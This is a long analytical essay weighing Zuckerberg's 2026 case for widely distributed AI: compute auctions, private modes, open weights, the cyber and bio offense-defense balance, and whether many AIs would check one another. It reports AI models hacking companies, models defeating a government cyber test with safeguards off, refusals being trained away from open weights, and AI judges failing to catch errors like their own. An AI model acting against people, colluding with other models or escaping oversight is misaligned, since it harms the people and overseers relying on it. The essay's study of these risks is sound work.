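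Meta may not fully control what it trains either. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, responded to the essay by pointing to at least three recent occasions when AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. Goertzel's objection assumes that Meta would hold the power, but Aguirre doubts that anyone would.

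The supplier also chooses the agent's defaults, meaning what it does when the user hasn't specified. If someone asks for a hotel in Lisbon, the agent might pick one from hundreds of reasonable options. The user sees the hotel it chose but doesn't know why it rejected the others.

Meta makes its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. PPC Land notes that the word "advertising" never appears in Zuckerberg's essay, which promises a free version for billions of people without explaining who will pay for it. Tech Policy Press warns that the public shouldn't trust a personal assistant if advertisers can pay to have it steer its user. Zuckerberg hasn't said whether Meta's agents would work this way. A single user could hardly detect such steering. Researchers might detect it by having thousands of people ask for the same kind of hotel and comparing the answers,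 though personal agents are supposed to give different people different answers.

The defaults also involve values. Zuckerberg promises that agents will follow their users' values, but in the section on American leadership he writes that the leading AI systems should "encode our values" and that America should distribute them widely. It isn't clear which values an agent would follow if a user in Jakarta disagreed with American ones.

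Meta's firmest promise is the fully private mode for personal data. Axios reports that this would go far beyond Meta's current protections, under which its assistant may train on nearly every interaction. Zuckerberg's comparison with WhatsApp is somewhat oversimplified. WhatsApp carries messages between phones, so the phones can hold the keys and the servers never need to read anything. But an agent has to read your messages to answer them, so if it runs in Meta's data center, the text must be readable there, at least inside the chip that processes it.

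Some chips can seal off a computation from the machine's owner and produce a signed record of the software they are running. Outside experts could compare that record with published code. Most users would have to trust the experts, which is a lot better than having to trust Meta. But Zuckerberg doesn't say whether the private mode would use this method, or whether people would have to turn the mode on themselves. His history on privacy also gives people little reason to trust him. Shimabukuro quotes The Register's Thomas Claburn, who recalled that Zuckerberg declared "The Future is Private" in 2019 while running an advertising business that depended on people having less privacy.

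Meta also has the power to divide up compute. Customers in the auction could see what they paid, but not how much capacity Meta had kept for itself or whether its own projects had to bid against them. A stockbroker who ran an exchange and traded on it would face rules about this conflict of interest.

Zuckerberg makes no promise about the last power, which is to change or withdraw the service. He says nothing about letting users keep an old version they like, or move their agent to a rival with everything it has learned about them. The better the agent knows someone, the harder it would be to leave. A person who had relied on an agent for ten years might put up with a lot of advertising to avoid starting again.

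### A court case with a compute auction

A simple model shows how much the auction might matter when one side in a lawsuit can buy more compute for its superintelligent lawyer.

A patient and an insurance company are fighting over a $40,000 hospital bill. The patient can afford $100 of compute and the insurer can afford as much as it likes. As a pessimistic assumption, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the compute they use between them. If the insurer spends *x* dollars, its expected gain is:

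40,000 × *x* / (*x* + 100) − *x*

This is highest when *x* is $1,900. The insurer then has 95 percent of the compute and a 95 percent chance of winning, whatever the merits of the case.

If the patient could also spend freely, each side would do best to spend $10,000. Their chances would be even, as Zuckerberg hopes, but together they would pay half the value of the disputed bill to whoever sold them the compute.

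Lower prices wouldn't help the patient in this model. If compute became ten times cheaper, both sides would get ten times as much for the same money, and the odds would stay the same. An auction that guarantees everyone the lowest price can therefore leave the imbalance unchanged.

The assumption is too pessimistic for many cases, because they have a limited number of good arguments. If $50 of compute is enough to find every point worth making about a parking fine, a driver with $100 has all she needs and the city gains nothing by spending more. Cheap compute would help a great deal in such cases, and Zuckerberg is probably right that justice would be fairer than it is today. His claim is less convincing for a case with two million documents and a dozen expert witnesses, where there is nearly always something else to check. An insurer can also reuse its research in thousands of similar cases,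 while the patient has only one.

A court could fix this by giving both sides the same amount of compute, much as some countries pay for a poor defendant's lawyer. But that would be a public decision about how to divide compute, whereas an auction divides it by how much people can pay.

### Who owns the machines

Meta would not be the only company with this kind of power. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026). Meta is building data centers to catch up with them. If it succeeds, the world will have five giant suppliers instead of four, which is an improvement but still far from billions of people holding power.

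Ellen Goodman, a law professor, argues that control over compute is as powerful a tool of domination as the secret model weights that Zuckerberg criticizes. Someone who downloads an open-weight model too big for a laptop doesn't depend on the company that made it, but still has to rent machines to run it, quite possibly from one of those four companies.

Zuckerberg's plan to reserve most compute for people's own goals doesn't satisfy Goodman, because the companies would decide how to divide the compute and enforce that decision on themselves. The promise would also be hard to measure. Zuckerberg wants to serve small businesses as well as individuals, so Meta could presumably count compute used for a shoe shop's advertising campaign as serving people's own goals.

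Zuckerberg explicitly includes businesses among those who shouldn't monopolize superintelligence, and he expects people to check companies as well as governments, so Goodman goes too far in saying that concentrated private power is unimportant in Zuckerberg's theory. But Zuckerberg offers people no way to check the companies that own the compute, other than switching to another one.

Control of AI models is concentrated too. A Bloomberg article republished by Jewish World Review describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the clear leaders and says both have focused more on controlling access to their technology. People who want the strongest AI therefore generally have to use it on its owner's terms. Zuckerberg admits that foreign labs have several advantages in open models, and he partly blames American restrictions on training data. Americans who want their own powerful model may therefore end up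 downloading a Chinese one.

Even a widely available service doesn't reach everyone equally. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues from the case of Southeast Asia that an affordable AI on a personal device is not enough, because access also depends on material conditions and institutions. For example, an AI lawyer, even a superintelligent one, would be of limited use to a farmer who lives two days from the nearest honest court.

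### Meta's record with open models

Meta's Llama models made it the best-known American advocate of open weights, but it kept some control through the license. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2 or its successors. Very few companies were that large, but they included Meta's biggest competitors. Critics called this kind of release "open-source washing." A TechCentral column predicted that Zuckerberg would drop the free models once he needed a return on the billions he was spending on AI.

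That is more or less what happened. Siegler describes in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash* how Meta brought in Alexandr Wang and his team to fix its models, spent billions on talent and data centers, and retired Llama. Meta also gave up on openness for a while, and its new flagship, Muse Spark, was closed.

In August 2026 Meta changed course again with Muse Glimmer, and Axios reported that the company promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Zuckerberg committed Meta to releasing only "some" open models, so he can still decide whether to open each one.

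This history doesn't show that Zuckerberg was ever insincere, since companies change their plans when their products fail. But people who built businesses on Llama, expecting each new version to be free, learned that Meta could end the arrangement whenever it liked. They could at least keep the models they had already downloaded, which customers of a closed service couldn't have done.

The new role for Meta's independent directors is meant to make release decisions less dependent on Zuckerberg. He acknowledges that Meta is "founder-controlled," but replies that the chief executives of all the frontier labs already have extensive authority over releases. This is a fair point about his rivals, but it doesn't make Meta's directors any more independent of him, since he effectively chooses them.

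The directors' new powers are also fairly narrow. As Zuckerberg describes them, they cover safety at release, but not the auction, the defaults, the private mode or the decision to close a model that used to be open. They don't seem to cover models that Meta never releases either, which is a strange omission given how much Zuckerberg fears labs that keep powerful models for themselves. A board that took this danger seriously would want to review what the company was running internally.

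### Does it matter that Meta would gain?

Most of Zuckerberg's proposals would be good for Meta. Platformer points out that building data centers faster may help the cloud business Meta is starting, and that controls on chip exports help its open models compete with Chinese ones. *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”* says that leaders in technology markets generally keep their technology proprietary, while competitors who are behind call for open standards. It reports that in August most analysts put Meta's AI in the third tier, behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the first and xAI in the second.

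In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees with much of Zuckerberg's argument but rejects him as its advocate. Masnick has warned about centralized technology for years, including Meta's. He blames Zuckerberg more than anyone for replacing an open web, where anyone could build, with a closed store of data. One of his examples is Power Ventures, which let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. Facebook told it to stop and then sued. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that Power Ventures had broken an anti-hacking law by continuing to access Facebook, even though its users had given it permission.

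Masnick thinks Zuckerberg recognized the dangers of concentrated power almost exactly when Meta stopped being the company whose concentrated power mattered. Yank-Jacobs sees a longer habit of high-minded justifications that change with the political climate, as in Zuckerberg's repeated shifts on policing misinformation.

But Masnick agrees with basically everything Zuckerberg says about open models. So does the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026). They have tried to destroy Meta's business model, but say they "unfortunately have to agree with him" about open source and decentralization. They call open-source AI vital for defending against a future in which oligarchs control everything. Both Masnick and the group would clearly rather disagree with Zuckerberg, so their support is more convincing than that of a company that releases open models itself.

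An argument can be sound no matter who profits from it. We can judge whether absolute rulers tend to look after their subjects without considering whether Meta benefits from the answer. Likewise, OpenAI and Anthropic might profit from rules that kept free competitors away, but this doesn't make their safety concerns false.

But the essay makes promises as well as arguments. Whether Meta will keep its auction fair, its private mode private and its models open depends on what it wants in the future. Its incentives are reassuring for now, because a company that is behind has good reasons to give models away. If Meta took the lead, those reasons would be much weaker because it would have the most to lose by sharing, and its openness would matter most to everyone else.

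### What real control would require

Users would need to be able to leave without losing very much. A new agent would have to be able to read the old one's memory and instructions, so an export button that produced a huge file of old conversations wouldn't be enough. The user would also have to be free to let the new agent into her email, bank and social media accounts, which is difficult because the companies that run those accounts can object. Power Ventures's users had agreed to let it into their Facebook accounts, but Facebook had not, and Facebook won in court.

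Open weights would let users keep the model, so they could stay with the old version if the supplier changed its agents in a way they disliked. Most people don't have the hardware or patience to run a large model at home, so they would also need independent companies willing to host it. If a supplier doubled its price, a user could then move the same agent, with its memories, to another host within days. Even if few users ever did this, the supplier would have to treat the others better if it knew they could leave.

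Independent hosts also need computing power, and Goodman borrows from older industries to help them get it. Owners of compute could have to serve customers without discriminating among them, as common carriers such as railroads and telephone companies must. They could also have to disclose how much capacity they control, who gets it (including themselves) and at what price. Governments could provide some compute directly, as New York has begun to do for researchers through its Empire AI project. Goodman's most original suggestion is that companies building data centers should set aside "civic compute credits" for nonprofits, schools and local governments, as American cable companies had to set aside channels for the public.

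Matt Lane, a lawyer at Fight for the Future, told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open source. That seems a little strong, because users would get free software they could change. But they would all still depend on Meta for the next version, so Lane is right to want as many competing developers as possible.

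People currently have to choose between nearly complete control over a model like Muse Glimmer and a stronger model that somebody else controls. The patient fighting the insurance company would probably take the stronger one, as would most people in a dispute. Releasing the weights of stronger models would make that choice easier and keep companies from altering a grandmother's agent against her wishes, but it would also keep them from altering the agent of a fraudster or anyone else who wants to cause harm.

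## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

Zuckerberg proposes to counter the fraudster by giving victims equally good AI. Meta predicts in its essay that if everyone had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, every technical system would be safer than it is today. Whether that is true depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against the attack. Even if everyone had equal access, the amount of damage would depend mostly on how vulnerable the targets are.

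### What happens when both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the balance when attackers and defenders become more capable together. One of their examples is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. They treat everyone who wants the flaws fixed as a single defender, and their simplest model comes down to this:

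Zero days the attacker has = flaws the attacker finds × the share of all flaws that the defender has missed

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds 10, about one of the attacker's ten will also be on the defender's list, leaving him about nine he can use. If each finds 50, he has about 25. But if each finds 90, he is back down to about nine, and if both find all 100, he has none. So equal improvements in searching help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

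They find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, at least partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940.

Defenders come out ahead in the end only if fully protecting a weak point makes it safe and they can protect every weak point. A ship under missile attack probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target, ten missiles against ten interceptors means about two hits on the ship, while a hundred against a hundred means about twenty. Adding missiles and interceptors in equal numbers therefore helps the attacker, because the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

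The model treats each conflict as a single round, so it leaves out speed. It also assumes that a flaw stops being a problem as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice somebody still has to repair it before an attacker exploits it. Defense therefore wins at high levels of capability when fixes take few resources, arrive fast and reach every target.

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that highly optimized tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would favor the defender and help Zuckerberg's case. If both sides used the same AI and it gave them the same list of 50 flaws, the attacker would have no zero days, as long as the defenders ran it first and acted on the results. Defenders also do better if they search harder. In the model, if the attacker finds 50 flaws and the defender finds 90, only five are left to exploit. This is closer to Zuckerberg's argument about misuse, in which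 he expects defenders to have more compute than criminals.

The rate of deaths in conflict has no obvious long-run trend even though weapons have changed enormously, which some people find reassuring. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that this suggests some kind of stability but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offense and defense. For example, cities have little defense against nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945, mostly because governments fear retaliation. The threat of retaliation would not deter an attacker whom nobody could identify.

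*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance between offense and defense, and that peace comes from statecraft more than from inventions. Even a defensive technology such as an anti-missile system can be destabilizing. The essay makes a partial exception for AI and especially biotechnology, where it describes speeding up some defenses as very promising.

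### Finding flaws and fixing them

In July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign it, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

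The signatories concede that developers can't control model weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities to detect and simulate attacks. They also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

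The argument that wide access helps defenders is older than AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's comparison between open-source software and military secrets. Swire argued that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws in software are hard to hide anyway and programmers who learn of one can fix it. But he argued that an army gains little by publishing a map of its land mines, because outsiders can't tell it much about them that it doesn't already know.

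The letter makes a good case that defenders need strong models, but they could often use closed ones. Open weights have advantages in an emergency, because a company can run the model on its own machines without its private records leaving the building, and no supplier can cut off the service halfway through. Hugging Face's use of open models, which Zuckerberg cites, shows that they can help with repairs after a break-in, but it provides little evidence about whether wide access prevents more break-ins than it causes.

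Better evidence about attackers comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, one of the two open models, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

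The gap had been six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Attackers will also pay less. A full run on one of these networks cost about $85 with the older closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro was also less capable.

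In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much harder test. Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak path built in for models to find. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had the models work without human help.

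Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network had no human security team, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the test doesn't show that they could break into a well-guarded bank. Even so, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling," and the UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve the test until next year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

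If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, a model about as good as GPT-6.2 Astra could become available for anyone to download between roughly March and June 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the biggest recent jumps.

The Zero Energy result is alarming, but it is also the best argument for wide access. If the fictional company had been real, it could have run the same model against its own network first and found the way in for $168. A small clinic could afford that, but not a team like the one that built the test. This is what Zuckerberg means by securing the "long tail" of systems. The clinic would still need someone to fix what the model found.

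### Systems that nobody patches

So far defenders have been very good at finding flaws. The NCSC's chief executive says that major suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. Martin reported in early November that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

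By the end of the month the NCSC was describing "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using software designed for testing a company's own defenses, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Open models therefore already contribute to the problem, but restricting them would not stop the illegal resale of access to closed models.

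None of the weaknesses in these attacks was new, and the NCSC says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. That is encouraging for well-managed networks, but on others AI is finding forgotten passwords and unprotected connections that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes a defender who keeps investing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organizations that lag behind and points out that attackers gain if they invest something and defenders invest nothing. For example, if a hospital scanner runs on a ten-year-old operating system and its manufacturer has gone bankrupt, nobody will ever write a patch for it. Wider access to AI then adds potential attackers without making the scanner any more secure.

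Even when a patch exists, it protects only the machines that install it. A patch that reaches 95 percent of a million machines leaves 50,000 exposed, and publishing it alerts attackers to the flaw.

Zuckerberg expects AI to update systems as well as search them for flaws. This would solve much of the problem if owners could trust it, but at the moment they mostly can't. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon explains that attackers can tell they have succeeded because the break-in works, and that such a clear signal suits automated tools. Defenders often have no such signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch could shut down the business as thoroughly as an attack would, and Chismon points out that defenders, unlike attackers, have to answer to the board. A person therefore has to approve each change, which slows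 defenders down.

Defenders' position could improve. The NCSC is building its own system of agents, called Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. If agents became reliable enough to repair a clinic's network overnight without breaking anything, defenders would have cheap, fast fixes that reached nearly everyone. Provably secure code would help even more. So Zuckerberg may well be right about cybersecurity in the long run. His argument is weaker for the next few years, because attackers can already automate most of their work and defenders can't. Giving defenders new models first, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with some of theirs, is one way to shorten that period.

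### When the cure takes longer than the attack

Dario Amodei replied to the open letter three days after its date, in a statement Anthropic published. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

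Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash program to develop and distribute Covid vaccines.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but defenses are harder to distribute in biology than in software. A software patch is a file, so copying it costs almost nothing and it can reach another continent in seconds. A vaccine has to be tested in clinical trials, manufactured and shipped under refrigeration, and some people will refuse to take it.

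Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020. American regulators authorized it in December, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. A superintelligence that could design a vaccine instantly would have saved only those first few days, unless it could also speed up the later steps.

The delay matters because diseases spread exponentially. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 people and the number of infections doubles every four days. If nothing slowed it down, more than 100 million people would have caught the disease after 80 days. In reality, growth would slow as people stayed at home, but even a vaccine developed in 100 days could come too late to prevent a disaster.

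Having a better model than the attacker may not help much either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a very capable AI for predicting how proteins behave might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker AI. This is a serious problem for Zuckerberg, whose main answer to misuse is that defenders will have more compute. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but they also list how to steer this balance as an open question.

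In an essay published two weeks after Amodei's statement, Zuckerberg proposes controlling harmful materials and speeding up cures. Both measures address the right problem, because they deal with the physical world, where defenders are slow. Controlling materials only works if they are scarce enough, which Amodei doubts. But even an attack that used ordinary equipment might need something distinctive, such as made-to-order DNA, and the companies that sell it can check customers' orders.

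Faster approval of treatments would save months, but somebody would still have to manufacture and deliver billions of doses. Good ventilation and stockpiles of masks can be ready before a new disease appears, and they work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has invented yet. They come closest to meeting the conditions for defense to win, and hospitals and schools can start putting them in place without superintelligence.

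Zuckerberg suggests that such attacks have been rare because there is little money in them. Another possible reason is that few of the people who wanted to carry one out had the skill. If skill was the obstacle, AI could remove it, so the two explanations lead to very different predictions about how common attacks will become.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence that a chatbot's instructions were no substitute for laboratory skill. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best ones, and it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The trial also did not test whether AI helps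 a trained biologist who has the practical skills and lacks only some specialized knowledge.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this is due more to luck than to careful choice, and we can't put a ball back.

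Nuclear weapons show that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on luck. They require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, so only states have built them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a bit of metal and a battery. Scott Alexander's parable about a bomb made from car parts makes the same point, although his bombs go off mostly by accident, while Bostrom worries about people who would use one on purpose.

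The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. They also can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and the population is large and varied enough to include a few people who would choose mass destruction.

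Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. If it is, stopping every would-be mass murderer in advance could take surveillance of almost everyone almost all the time, and he admits that a tyrant could use the same system. So the more dangerous it is to give everyone a technology, the more people would demand the kind of central power that Zuckerberg fears.

But whether an invention is a black ball depends partly on which inventions came before it. An engineered virus is much less dangerous to a civilization that already has clean indoor air and can produce vaccines in weeks. The order in which AI delivers its inventions may therefore matter more than whether it favors attack or defense overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly concludes that working out which side the balance favors in cybersecurity probably isn't very useful, since the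 goal either way is to push it further toward defense.

### A billion users

The more people have access, the better the defenses have to be. The figures below are for a hypothetical case in which each person with access to some very powerful AI independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it to cause a catastrophe. They are not estimates of the real risk.

| People with access | Share of attempts that defenses stop | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
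| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | None | About 63% |
| 1 billion | 99% | About 1% |
| 10,000 vetted users | None | 0.001% |

If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a billion, a billion users would cause one catastrophe on average, and the chance of none is about 37 percent.

The first row is a problem for anyone who relies on most people being good, as Altman did in 2015. Even if 999,999,999 people out of a billion are decent, the chance of a good outcome is still below 50%. The good majority helps only by building defenses, so the case for wide access depends on how well those defenses work.

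The second row shows that defenses could help greatly. But stopping 99 percent of attempts is a demanding standard for a new disease, and it still leaves the risk a thousand times higher than with the vetted group. To match that group, the defenses would have to stop 99.999 percent. If the 1 percent risk is annual, it adds up to about 39 percent over fifty years.

However, the third row understates the risk from vetted users. They may be more trustworthy than the public, but they also know more and have better equipment. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. If each of the ten thousand vetted users had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1 percent, the same as for a billion people with good defenses.

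The calculation also leaves out what the ten thousand might do together, which is Zuckerberg's main concern. Suppose that restricting the AI to them raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by two percentage points, and that the dictatorship would be as bad as the catastrophe. Open access would then be safer than restricted access if defenses were 99 percent effective, but far more dangerous without those defenses. A lot therefore depends on whether the defenses exist before everyone gets the AI.

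The answer depends on the technology. Most cyberattacks are expensive nuisances, and a society can survive thousands of them while it improves its defenses. For these attacks, it makes more sense to ask whether total damage goes up or down than to ask how likely a single attack is to succeed. The chance of a single success matters for engineered pandemics, because even one success in a billion attempts would be too many.

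### Waiting for the first disaster

Zuckerberg would change his strategy on biology once harmful examples began to emerge, and the signatories of the open letter also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of," such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack.

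This objection is a problem for people who favor many AIs. One of their best arguments is that such a world can learn from its mistakes, but it can do that only if the early mistakes are small.

Releasing a model's weights also makes it harder to change course. If a company discovers that criminals are misusing a closed model, it can monitor for dangerous requests, strengthen the safeguards, ban the users or withdraw the model. None of these works reliably once the weights are public, because a copy can run without any contact with the developer, even on a laptop with no internet connection. A government could make it illegal to possess the weights, but it couldn't find every copy, and the people it was most worried about would be the least likely to delete theirs.

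Safeguards trained into the model don't solve this. AISI notes that developers can train a model to decline harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo the training easily. One of the Chinese models it tested occasionally refused a task, but this barely slowed the testers.

A developer can't take back a model after releasing it openly, so when nobody knows how dangerous the model is, there is good reason to keep it closed and test it first, as Amodei proposes. But waiting leaves the clinic's network insecure in the meantime. Waiting does less harm in biology, because very few people need a model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous.

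Developers might also be able to release a model that never learned the most dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models. This did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of relevant text, and found this much harder than retraining models whose safeguards were added at the end of training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool.

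Amodei also calls recent research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training promising for open models. The name suggests that the method keeps certain kinds of knowledge in separate parts of a model, so a developer could leave some of those parts out of the public version.

Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity. A model can be excellent at programming, accounting or teaching French without any knowledge of virology, so most users would never notice that it was missing. But repairing insecure code requires understanding what makes it insecure, and it's hard to see how anyone could remove the knowledge attackers use without also removing what defenders need.

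That could lead to a reasonable division, with strong open models for securing networks and tighter limits on a narrow part of biology. Zuckerberg and Amodei might both accept some version of it, since Zuckerberg is much less confident about biology than about software. It would probably work better for today's models than for the superintelligence Zuckerberg wants to build, which might still work out a good deal of virology without having read a paper on it.

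## Would many AIs keep one another in check?

The police can arrest a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, but it is harder to see who would stop an AI that worked against people on its own. If it were much more capable than its makers, they might not notice what it was doing, and perhaps only another AI could catch it.

Mark Zuckerberg expects AI agents with different goals to restrain one another naturally, as competitors do in an economy. Companies also have auditors, but an auditor will catch a dishonest company only if she doesn't make the same mistakes as its accountants, isn't part of the fraud, has enough staff to go through the books, and answers to the shareholders.

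AIs that check one another would have to meet similar conditions. They must fail independently, so that when one goes wrong the others mostly don't. They must not collude. They must be roughly equal in strength, and one AI could upset that balance by improving itself until it was far ahead of the others. They must also remain answerable to people.

The last condition is easy to overlook, but rivals can fight each other without protecting anyone else. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent an army to Mexico to stop Hernán Cortés, who was conquering it against the governor's orders. Cortés defeated the army, recruited most of the survivors and went on to destroy the Aztec empire.

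### Ten systems and one flaw

Suppose there are ten equally strong AI systems, each with a 10 percent chance of being badly misaligned. People would be in serious trouble if six or more were misaligned, because the misaligned systems would then outnumber the aligned ones. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ones.

If the systems fail independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them are misaligned is:

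(number of ways to pick *k* systems out of ten) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*)

If ten AI systems each have a 10 percent chance of going wrong, independently of one another, the chance that six or more go wrong is about 0.015 percent, or one in 6,800. But if all ten share the same flaw, they go wrong together, and the chance rises to 10 percent.

| How the systems fail | At least one misaligned | Six or more misaligned |
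| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 65% | 0.015% |
| Independently, apart from a 1% chance of a flaw they all share | 62% | 1% |
| All together | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, each system still has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned overall, but a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw makes a misaligned majority nearly 70 times as likely as it would be if the systems were fully independent. Ten developers whose systems were almost independent could therefore be much less safe than they thought.

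One argument against having many AIs is that at least one is more likely to be misaligned. If each system independently has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten is. Nine aligned AIs may well be able to contain a misaligned one, but if it can do irreparable damage before they react, ten systems are more dangerous than one.

### How alike are today's models?

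Researchers can't yet reliably measure whether two AI models share a hidden aim, but they can measure whether the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

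*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models from other developers. The researchers also had models judge whether other models' answers were right, without an answer key, which bears more directly on Zuckerberg's argument. A large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model, from Meta, right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41. Even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, all nine judges favored models that made mistakes like their own, so a judge can't be relied on to catch an error it would have made itself.

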